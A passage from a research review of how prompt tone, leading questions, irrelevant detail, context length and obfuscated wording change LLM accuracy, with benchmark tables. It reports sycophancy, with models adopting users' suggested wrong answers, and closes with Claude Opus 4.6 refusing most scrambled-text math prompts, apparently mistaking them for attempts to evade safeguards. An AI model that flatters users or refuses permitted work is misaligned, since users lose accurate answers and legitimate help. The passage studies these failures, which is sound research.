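| | July 2026 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2026 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| | July 2026 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2026 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
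| | July 2026 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 88.6 |

In May, threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points, or about 63 questions, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. Differences that large on 570 questions are not chance. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that GPT-5 nano treats hostile wording as a possible policy violation and focuses on that instead of the problem, but they call this explanation speculative. The published scores also do not separate wrong answers from missing ones, so they don't show whether the threats made the model choose wrongly or give no usable answer.

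The large losses had disappeared by July. The gap between the best and worst of the seven tones was 0.8 points for GPT-5 nano and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But the researchers had changed several things at once. A system prompt now told the models to reason step by step. All seven prefixes were 18 to 25 words long, whereas in May the neutral version had no prefix and the flattering ones were several sentences long. The threats were also reworded. Any of these changes could explain why the losses disappeared.

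An informal test of six open models used nine one- or two-sentence prefixes, including flattery, guilt, a threat and urgency. On GPQA Diamond, the median accuracy across the models was lower with every prefix, by between 1.2% (the threat) and 6.8% (urgency) relative to the baseline. The stated relative standard error was 8.6%, so none of the nine differences can be distinguished from noise. The fact that all nine were losses adds little evidence, because all were compared with the same single run of the direct questions. If that run scored high by chance, every prefix would seem to do harm. The test also covered programming and common misconceptions, for 27 results in all. Two were more than twice the standard error, and about one would be expected by chance. Both were losses on the misconceptions, one with a request for an expert's voice and the other with the phrase "treat it as make-or-break".

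### Instructions hidden in the tone

Rude and urgent prefixes often contain instructions as well as a tone. The urgent prefix in the informal test included an instruction to "prioritize speed". In the July experiment, the rude prefix began "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and even the neutral one included a request for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". A model that reasons less after such a prefix may be following its instructions, which a polite user could also have given.

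Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all ten of its July runs, so its individual answers can be compared without run-to-run noise. It answered 503 of the 570 questions correctly with the neutral prefix and 486 with the rude one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got right with the neutral prefix and wrong with the rude one, which leaves eight that changed the other way. McNemar's test gives

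χ² = (|25 − 8| − 1)² / (25 + 8) = 256 / 33 = 7.8

which is above the 3.84 needed for significance. The result deserves some discount, because these were the best and worst of seven tones.

In about 20 of the 25 questions, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. On a question about an object launched from a moving truck, the model with the rude prefix applied the textbook rule that 45 degrees gives the greatest range, ignored the truck's speed and finished in 435 tokens. With the neutral prefix, it worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and got the answer right. The rude prefix told the model to be brief, but its responses averaged 1,652 tokens, compared with 1,222 with the neutral prefix and 2,195 with the polite one. Tone changed the length of the responses much more than their accuracy, which affects cost when usage is billed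 by the token.

*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) reports that tone changed how strictly models graded the relevance of documents to a search. A DeepSeek model was lenient with neutral wording and stricter with very polite or very rude wording. The stricter grades agreed better with the reference grades, which were also strict. If the reference grades had been lenient, the same shift could have looked like a loss of accuracy. This may be one reason why some studies find that rudeness helps and others find that it harms. The rude prompts also changed the instructions about how much to explain, so here too, tone was not the only difference.

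### How FramingQA tests leading questions

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) introduces FramingQA, a benchmark in which the facts stay the same while the question suggests different answers. It starts from 756 contexts, each a fixed text or task with an answer chosen by experts: 294 in law, 200 in finance, 100 in medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. For each context, the experts also chose plausible wrong options and wrote a rationale for each option. A language model drafted questions from these notes, and the experts accepted or rejected every draft. The benchmark contains 54,756 questions, of which 662 are neutral and 54,094 suggest an answer.

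The suggestion can enter in three places:

- At the root level, the question names an option, as in "Is this A?"
- At the propositional level, the question comes with a premise that points towards an option, as in "based on" followed by a detail from the text.
- At the global level, a premise and a question that both favour the same option appear together.

At each level, some questions favour the correct option and others favour a wrong one. Yes/no questions also come in a plain form ("Is this A?") and a negated form ("This is not A, correct?"). Negating a question reverses its correct answer without changing the option it names, so a model that always answers yes gets exactly half of these questions right.

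One of the legal contexts is a post from someone who wants to bring a small claim against a national chain. The branch they dealt with has closed, and they ask whom to file against. The task is to categorize the legal problem. The correct category is "courts", and the wrong option is "consumer". The table shortens the questions and shows the correct reply followed by the reply of the model in the example.

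| Level | Question in its plain form | Plain: right / model | Negated: right / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Is this a courts question? | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| Root | Is this a consumer question? | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Propositional | Is it a courts question, based on the user asking how to file? | Yes / Yes | No / No |
| Propositional | Is it a courts question, based on the user's annoyance with a closed store? | No / Yes | Yes / No |
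| Global | Given that the user is starting a small claim, is it a courts question? | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| Global | Given the user's annoyance with a closed store, is it a consumer question? | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |

The model answers correctly six times out of 12, a mean accuracy of 50%. At the root and global levels it always answers yes, both when asked whether this is a courts question and when asked whether it is not.

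Strict accuracy gives credit for a context only if the model gets every version right. With *C* contexts, and a mark *I* of 1 or 0 for each question *q* about context *c*, the formula is

strict accuracy = (1/*C*) Σ_c Π_q *I*_cq × 100%

A single zero makes the product zero, so the small-claims context scores zero. The measure is severe because each context averages 63 yes/no questions or 33 multiple-choice ones. A model that answered each yes/no question correctly 99% of the time, with errors spread at random, would have a strict accuracy of only 53%.

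### What leading questions did to accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, limiting each answer to a few tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. On the yes/no questions, mean accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 61.0%, little better than always answering yes. Strict accuracy over all versions was zero for every model, which is unsurprising given the low mean accuracy.

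The multiple-choice questions are more informative because they have a neutral version as a baseline. Accuracy on the neutral questions was 55–62%. Averaged over the three levels, it rose to 70–90% when the framing favoured the correct option and was 48–62% when the framing favoured a wrong one. The table gives the percentages for the root level, where the question only names an option, and the strict accuracy over all the multiple-choice versions.

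| Model | Correct option named | Wrong option named | Gap in points | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 27.5 | 60.4 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.5 | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 29.3 | 60.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5 | 41.3 | 43.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 47.7 | 33.9 | 14.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 35.2 |
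| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 34.3 | 50.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.0 | 6.3 | 31.1 |

Within each family, the larger model followed the suggestion less often. This lowered its accuracy when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have ranked the small models first. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy varied by only six points depending on which option the question named, compared with 50 points for the 8B model.

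Even the larger models got every version right in at most about a third of contexts. Framing doesn't account for some of that failure, since no model answered more than 62% of the neutral questions correctly. Strict accuracy was far higher than it would be if each model's errors were spread at random, so the models were reliably correct in some contexts and failed repeatedly in others.

Adding a premise to a leading question changed little, and most models scored a few points higher at the global level than at the root level when the suggestion was wrong. When a premise alone pointed towards a wrong option, accuracy was between 67% and 85%, higher than on the neutral questions. Kim and colleagues describe the question at this level as neutral, but their published templates name the correct option in the question, as in "Is this A based on" followed by a premise for B. If the multiple-choice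 questions followed the templates, they revealed the correct answer, so the high scores are not evidence that misleading premises are harmless.

The published results do not separate law, finance and medicine, so it is unclear which field is most vulnerable. Results for the robot tasks are reported separately from those for the text questions. In the robot tasks, GPT-4.1 mini planned the robot's actions, and each instruction stated a purpose. For example, "for decoration" fits an instruction to put a candle on a table, while "for clearing the table" conflicts with it. The robot completed 56% of the task on average with a neutral instruction, 55% with a fitting purpose and 52% with a conflicting one. The conflicting purpose made no difference to tasks without constraints on place or order, but it lowered completion from 66% to 59% where the position of objects mattered. These losses are much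 smaller than those of the small models on text, but the model and the kind of task were also different.

### Tags and buried falsehoods

Many of FramingQA's questions end in "correct?" or "right?", and recent commercial models may react to such tags differently from the open models FramingQA tested. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. These decisions have no correct answer, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy. In five of six model families, older models agreed at least as often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" as with "Is Luna the better choice?", while the newest models agreed less often with the tagged version. This resistance was specific to the tag, since agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models, when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before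 the neutral question.

Parikh also shows that the same models can seem strongly resistant to a tag or almost unaffected by it, depending on the neutral question used as the baseline. The tag lowered agreement by an average of 7.1 points relative to "Is Luna the better choice?" The average change was 17.0 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and 1.4 points when every version named both options.

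A false premise may also be more likely to mislead a model when the question is about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests the small model Minerva-7B on 25 falsehoods, each presented in several ways and always with an invitation to correct it. The model went along with three falsehoods when the prompt stated them openly and one when they appeared in leading questions. It went along with 18 when the prompt took them for granted, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The open and assumed versions produced different results for 17 falsehoods, and in 16 of these the model went along with only the assumed version. A split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The result covers only one small model, but that model clearly had the knowledge to reject most of these falsehoods when the prompt drew attention to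 them.

### Whether a premise is evidence

A sensible person also takes notice of what other people say. If a user is fairly sure that the capital is Sydney, that is some evidence for Sydney, and a reader who knows little about Australia might reasonably accept it. On this view, a model that changes its answer has done nothing wrong, even if the new answer is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified change:

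*P*(Sydney | remark) / *P*(Canberra | remark) = [*P*(Sydney) / *P*(Canberra)] × [*P*(remark | Sydney) / *P*(remark | Canberra)]

Suppose that users name Sydney 70% of the time if it is Australia's capital and 20% of the time if Canberra is. By Bayes' rule, when a user names Sydney, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 3.5. A reader who began with 90% for Canberra and 8% for Sydney should still prefer Canberra, by about three to one, but one who began with 50% for Canberra and 40% for Sydney should switch to Sydney, even though that answer is wrong. *BASIL* (2025) uses this rule as a standard and measures how far a user's stated opinion moves a model's probabilities away from what the evidence justifies.

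Models treat suggestions partly as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, which is evidence against the explanation that they simply try to please the user. But they also gave the user's belief more weight than an unnamed third party's, although neither came with any reason to trust it.

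FramingQA has two good answers to the objection. First, its premises come from text the model has already read, so mentioning the closed store again adds no information and should not change the problem's category. The option that a question names is uninformative too, since the root-level multiple-choice questions name the correct option a quarter of the time, the same rate as a random choice among four. The second answer comes from the negated questions. No evidence can justify agreeing both that a post is a courts question and that it is not, however much weight a user's opinion deserves.

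Even when the facts are fixed, however, a model can have some reason to follow a suggested diagnosis. It does not know that the benchmark's suggestions are uninformative, and real users who name a diagnosis may have a reason. The models were also often unsure, as their 55% to 62% accuracy on the neutral questions shows. The medical cases are hard by design, with wrong options that share symptoms with the correct one. An unsure model that leans towards the suggested diagnosis is using a weak clue rather than abandoning an answer it knows. Scoring the suggestions only on contexts that a model answered correctly several times in the neutral form would help to separate these two behaviours.

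The added premise also changes the meaning of some questions. In the small-claims example, the right answer to "Is this a courts question?" is yes, but it becomes no when the question adds "based on" the user's annoyance with the store. The answer key is then based on whether the premise supports the category. All four of the model's replies at this level correctly identify the post as a courts question, yet two are marked wrong. There are 5,218 questions of this type, with a premise for a wrong option, or 14% of the yes/no questions. The categories can also overlap. FramingQA defines "consumer" to include small claims about the quality of service, so answering yes to "Is this a consumer question?" is defensible. Under strict accuracy, one such disputable answer is enough to reduce a context's score to zero.

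These problems do not affect the root-level multiple-choice results in the same way, because the question contains no premise and the model has to choose the best of four options. The gaps of 50 to 60 points in three of the small models are therefore the benchmark's best evidence that a leading question can lower accuracy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) provides similar evidence by comparing matched answers with and without a user's mistaken belief. In all three models tested, some correct or uncertain answers changed to the user's wrong one.

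Making a model ignore suggestions can also make it reject correct ones. Half of the suggestions that Shapira and colleagues tested would have corrected a model's own mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%. System prompts that warned the models against deferring to users also made them less willing to accept good corrections. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for methods that check a question's premises before answering it. The methods that caught more false premises tended to do worse on questions with true premises, which are most of the questions people ask.

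## Irrelevant detail and sheer length

It is unclear whether the irrelevant passage in the graduate economics study lowered accuracy through its content or by making the prompt longer. The same is true of any persona or anecdote added to a prompt. Some experiments try to separate the two effects by changing the content while keeping the length fixed, and others by adding length with as little content as possible.

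### Irrelevant statements in arithmetic problems

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems that lets a tester set the number of irrelevant statements and the number of reasoning steps separately. Each problem starts as a network of quantities linked by relations such as "one more than". Software finds the chain of steps that leads to the answer, then adds quantities that the chain never uses, so the answer cannot change. In one problem, finding the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus takes three steps, and the problem also includes the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which none of the steps needs.

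Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with one to 15 distractors and two to five steps, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Distractors did more damage on problems with more steps. The researchers describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors, and estimate that δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. The five-step exponent cannot hold over the whole range, because going from one distractor to 15 would multiply Grok-3-Beta's 57% error rate by 15^0.49, or 3.8, and push it above 100%.

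Step accuracy is also stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a single faulty equation in the working reduces the score to zero even if the final answer is right. Final-answer accuracy fell too but stayed relatively high. Every extra statement lengthens the problem, and GSM-DC has no version with the same amount of neutral text, so these results alone do not separate the effect of the statements' content from the effect of length.

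### Three kinds of distractor

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, compared different kinds of irrelevant detail in Bangla word problems. Suppose a problem states that Rina has 18 mangoes and sells 10, and asks how many are left. The researchers' three kinds of distractor would look like this:

- A related entity: "Her brother has 7 mangoes."
- Another attribute: "Each mango weighs 300 grams."
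- An event with no effect: "She planned to buy 5 more, but the shop was closed."

Error rates were highest with distractors about a related entity, at 46–94% depending on the group of models, compared with 24–81% for distractors about another attribute and 27–86% for those about an event that had no effect. These ranges overlap a good deal, and they include mistakes the models would have made without the distractors. The table gives overall results for five of the seven models on the larger of the two problem sets. Altered problems contained 2.7 distractors on average.

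| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, with distractors (%) | Tokens written, original | Tokens written, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.7 | 13.0 | 336 | 710 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7 | 26.9 | 349 | 399 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3 | 48.7 | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning) | 78.2 | 63.1 | 1,767 | 3,522 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 81.1 | 66.9 | 1,802 | 3,534 |

The two reasoning models wrote about twice as much when the problems contained distractors and still lost about 15 points of accuracy. Some of the loss seems to come from failing to identify which numbers are relevant. Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to write each solution as a network of quantities and to label the irrelevant ones. Without the labels, accuracy was 5.0 points lower on the problems with distractors but only 0.6 points lower on the original problems.

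Irrelevant detail does less harm on some tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests models on deductions from stated rules, adding irrelevant rules while keeping the necessary chain at four steps. It reports that most models stayed stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and that Qwen3.5 9B still answered everything correctly with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 dropped to 65% accuracy with 64.

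### Random text and look-alikes

A distractor can also have nothing to do with the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They report average drops of 9% to 80% across seven models and 11 datasets. The 80% figure depends heavily on the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores, and an ordinary average of the same 11 scores puts that model's drop at 45%. The averages also include tests of tool use and alignment, so the table shows percent accuracy on a single question-answering benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which is easier to interpret.

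| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.0 | 51.6 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.7 | 39.9 | 59.6 | 60.7 |

Every addition lowered accuracy, but look-alike text lowered it the most for only three of the seven models, one of them by a margin of just 0.2 points. Look-alike text did far more harm when the model had to find the answer in supplied documents. On one such dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84% to 81% with a random document and to 33% with look-alike text. GPQA questions come without source documents, so there is none for the look-alike text to displace.

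### Why related details compete

The simplest explanation for why a related detail does more harm is that it fits the calculation. The brother's 7 mangoes are the right kind of quantity to add or subtract, whereas a remark about the weather supplies no number. To leave the 7 out, a model has to keep track of whose mangoes the question is about.

A second reason lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it works out the next one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the share of attention that goes to the needed fact as

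*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ))

where *s* is the fact's score for relevance and *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else in the prompt. Suppose the needed fact scores 10. If 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0 each, the fact keeps 22,026 / 23,026, or 96%, of the attention. If a single related detail also scores 10, the fact's share falls to about half. A real model repeats this calculation in many places, called attention heads, but the example shows how one confusable detail can matter more than a page of filler.

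Measurements fit this account. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell and responses grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer responses. In arithmetic problems with irrelevant statistics about a cat and a dog, Qwen3 4B gave the distractor much more attention when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. That is only a correlation in one small model, and confusion about the problem could cause both.

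*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an intervention that stopped about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy that four models had lost to distractors on four benchmarks. The models were older, had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had not been further trained to act as assistants.

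They also found that unrelated text can do some harm and that related text can help. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. In the earlier example with only two candidates, a fall of that size would take "Canberra" from 88% to 71%, still in first place. Putting "The capital of France is Paris" in the same position raised the score of "Berlin" by 1.8, because the sentence demonstrates the kind of answer required. A related fact can therefore help with simple recall, but in arithmetic it can hurt by supplying a number that a model may wrongly use.

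### Different content at the same length

The kind of filler seems to affect accuracy more than length does. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models had to find a fact among 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens. They were almost always right when the filler was unrelated. Accuracy fell most when the other records had the same format but described different people. Records about people who shared the right person's surname reduced the two strongest models' accuracy less, so similar names cannot explain the loss.

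*MUDDLE* (2026) compared on-topic and random documents of matched length. GPT-5 mini's accuracy stayed near the baseline with random documents and fell more with on-topic ones, although the difference was small and varied between models. Even a small amount of confusable text may be enough to lower accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the total length fixed and replaced repetitive filler with misleading passages. For most models and datasets, the first 10% of those passages accounted for a disproportionate share of the accuracy loss.

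Liu reports a much larger effect of content, but it came from contradictory statements rather than irrelevant detail. Five small models had to recall a four-digit code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." One of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B, stayed at 96% accuracy or above with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was statements in the same format. Many of those statements gave the river a different code, so the question had more than one defensible answer. When the statements gave codes only for other things, all five models stayed 97% to 100% accurate in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. The result supports removing conflicting statements from a prompt, but it doesn't show that harmless background lowers accuracy.

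### Long inputs with the relevant text intact

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that a longer input by itself lowers a model's performance. They split problems from MMLU, GSM8K and other tests into the information needed and the question, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens between them. To check that the model could still find the information, they asked it in a separate run to recite the problem word for word.

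With longer prompts, accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85%, depending on the model and task, even though the models could usually recite the text. Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt. A model that can recite a passage does not necessarily use it while solving a problem, so the recitation test rules out only a failure to retrieve the text.

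The filler in that experiment was essays by the investor Paul Graham, and their content could distract a model, so Du and colleagues tried two emptier fillers. With spaces instead of essays, the two open models did better but still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. The researchers then masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the problem and the question, which were still thousands of positions apart. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy was 11.3 points lower with 3,750 masked tokens and 21.1 points lower with 30,000.

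The commercial models tested with spaces, now several generations old, were mostly more robust. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The exception was Claude, which lost 67.6 points on MMLU and fell to 14.6%. That score is well below random guessing, so many of its responses probably contained no readable answer.

Shortening the prompt restored much of the lost accuracy. Mistral 7B's GSM8K score at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when the model first copied out the relevant text and then solved the problem in a new prompt containing only that copy. The same procedure raised the score by 5.6 points when the original prompt had no filler, so some of the gain comes from the copying itself.

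### Whether masking is a fair control

Masking removes every word that could distract the model, so it seems to be the cleanest test of length. Liu replies that models rarely if ever see thousands of empty positions in training, so a masked prompt is unusual in a way that an ordinary long prompt is not. To measure how much length lowers accuracy, a tester also needs a control prompt with readable, neutral text in the same positions.

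In the task with the secret codes, Qwen2.5 1.5B was 96% to 99% accurate with 32,000 tokens of visible filler, depending on the kind of filler, and 48% to 54% accurate when the same filler was masked. One kind of filler lowered accuracy by 46 points when masked but not at all when visible, so the gap in positions caused the drop in this task.

This reply weakens the masking evidence more than it weakens the original claim. Recalling a code is a retrieval task, and Du and colleagues had already found that retrieval mostly survives long inputs. Their claim concerns what a model does with the text it retrieves. Liu has only one comparison of that kind, on MMLU with 4,096 tokens of filler and the same small model:

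| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5 |
| Masked text | 53.9 |
| Visible spaces | 36.0 |

Neutral text lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, less than a third of the loss from masking. The spaces lowered it by 23 points, though they had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Long runs of spaces are therefore also a poor way to test the effect of length alone. In Brittlebench, even a few spaces or quotation marks around a prompt disrupted some small models while adding almost no length.

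Liu also repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two larger models and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but did not test visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens. It is still unknown how much harm readable, neutral text of that length would do to reasoning. Du and colleagues' test with essays comes closest, but it does not separate the effect of length from any distraction the essays cause.

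### Prompts of ordinary length

The shortest filler in the masking experiments by Du and colleagues was 3,750 tokens, or roughly 2,800 words. Most personas, insults and anecdotes add from a few words to a few hundred, and the losses at 30,000 tokens cannot simply be scaled down to that length. Even at 3,750 masked tokens, the two open models lost only about 2 points on GSM8K.

Shorter filler has had small effects in tests. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, had models do simple tasks on many items at once, such as counting the positive reviews in a list. Adding about 190 tokens of repetitive filler to each item more than doubled the length but barely changed the average success rate, while adding more items lowered it sharply. Long prompts may therefore be hard because they contain more work, although an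 average over many models could hide a few that are sensitive to length.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of irrelevant content and length on logic puzzles. Its distractor rules mention some of the same properties as the real rules but never affect the conclusion. Twenty such rules lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 76.7% to 50.4%, while about 600 tokens of filler lowered it by only about one percentage point. The rules had little effect on stronger models, lowering the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 99.7% to 98.8% and that of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort from 98.1% to 96.4%.

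*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tests the effect of irrelevant text in somewhat longer prompts. Models had to find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced Korean sentence among as many as 100. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97% with four options and 72% with 100. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, the researchers added four kinds of irrelevant text before or after the question, bringing prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

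With 100 options, accuracy under the best and worst of these eight paddings differed by at most 14 points for the two Gemini models and a Korean model, A.X-4.0. The gap reached 47 points for another Korean model, HyperCLOVA X Think, on the easier set, where English padding was especially harmful. Lee and Son conclude that the main difficulty is choosing among similar sentences, not length. But the gap measures only how much the paddings' effects differ, so it would be zero if all eight lowered accuracy equally. It is therefore stronger evidence that the kind of padding matters to some models than that length is harmless.

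Given these controls, length is unlikely to explain most of the 12.3-point loss in economics, where the added passage was only about 37 words. The passage's apparent relevance is a more plausible cause, although graduate problems require longer reasoning than most of the tasks above. Length is also an unlikely cause when a one-line persona or insult lowers accuracy by several points. The likelier causes are the content of the line, a change in the system prompt or the grading. A tester who wants to rule out length should use more than one kind of readable neutral text as the placebo, instead of spaces or masked tokens, because a model such as HyperCLOVA X Think can react strongly to the language of the padding.

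## Obfuscated wording

Unlike a persona, an insult or a page of filler, obfuscation makes the question itself hard to read. Some methods scramble the letters or encode them with a cipher, and reversing this recovers the original question word for word. Others disguise the meaning by replacing names and plain statements with descriptions. These descriptions use ordinary words, but no fixed rule turns them back into the original, so it is harder to check that both versions ask the same thing.

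### Ciphers and probable sentences

Early experiments with ciphers showed that a model's accuracy on a mechanical task could depend on how probable the correct answer was as text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the rule was the same. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it got 97% right for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to training on next-word prediction, which favours likely text even when a task has only one correct answer.

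They claimed only that such tasks are harder for models, not impossible, and most of their prompts asked for an answer without written reasoning. Later work supports this caution. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 decoded most letter shifts poorly when it answered directly, but was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. GPT-4 could therefore apply the rule but had difficulty applying it to letters. The follow-up *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) examines o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and concludes that training for reasoning reduces the influence of probability but may not remove it.

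### Thirteen disguises for competition mathematics

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made models decode a text and then solve the problem it contained. They applied 13 disguises to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025:

- Three substitute or add words. They insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers, swap words for their opposites, or wrap terms in meaningless symbols.
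- Three mix the problem with another one, alternating by line, word or character.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.
- Four arrange the characters in a grid, which the reader follows in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth like a snake, either across the rows or down the columns.

Every prompt except those with doubled negatives, which need no key, includes the decoding rule in plain English and an instruction to recover the problem before solving it. Golikov and colleagues wrote programs that reverse each change exactly, so the disguised version contains all the information in the original. This is a much stronger guarantee than a person's judgement that two sentences mean the same. The wrappers conflict with ordinary notation, since an exponent of 2 can become "9(2)", which a mathematician would read as 18. But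 the prompt defines each wrapper, and the models performed fairly well on all the substitutions.

The tests covered eight models, with 8 or 16 samples per problem. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3 30B and 53% for Nemotron 7B, two open reasoning models. These appear to be relative drops, since some individual disguises caused a 100% drop. The averages combine mild disguises with severe ones. Qwen3 got no problems right when the prompt alternated the characters of two problems or used the zigzag grid.

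The two snake layouts illustrate how much accuracy depends on the form of obfuscation. The table shows "What is the capital of Australia?" in both layouts, with dots in place of spaces.

| Row | Snake across the rows | Snake down the columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What.is.the | Wis.calAuli |
| 2 | fo.latipac. | h..eat..saa |
| 3 | .Australia? | atthpioftr? |

On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran across the rows of the grid and 65% when it ran down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively. Both layouts contain the same mathematics, and Gemini solved nearly all of it in the row layout, so its 34-point drop came from difficulty reading the grid rather than a weaker grasp of mathematics.

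### What scrambling does to tokens

Tokenization is a likely explanation for the drop in accuracy. Typos like those in Brittlebench can split a common word into rare tokens, and reversing the letters of every word does this throughout the problem.

A grid read down its columns is harder for a model to read. Consecutive letters of the question are far apart in the sequence that the model receives, and the tokenizer may join unrelated neighbours into one token. The second row of the example contains "eat", which is not in the question. A person can find the letter below the "W" by looking down the page, but the model would have to count 11 characters and a line break, and tokens have different lengths and do not line up in columns.

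Tokenization explains why letters can be hard to recover, but it does not account for every loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) replaces the usual symbols in a programming language's formal rules with unfamiliar ones and tests whether models can still apply the rules. GPT-4o mini scored 8.4% when each unfamiliar symbol took several tokens and 7.0% when each took exactly one. With written reasoning, it scored 21.8% and 19.3%, respectively. All four scores are far below those with the usual symbols, so the number of tokens was not the main problem in this task. The test is weaker evidence about scrambled letters, because the model only had to treat each symbol as a unit, not rearrange its parts.

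### Refusals and unfinished answers

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, about as much as the weakest open models, but for a different reason. Golikov and colleagues reviewed its responses and found that it refused most of the prompts that required rearranging characters. They suggest that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around safeguards, though they did not test this.

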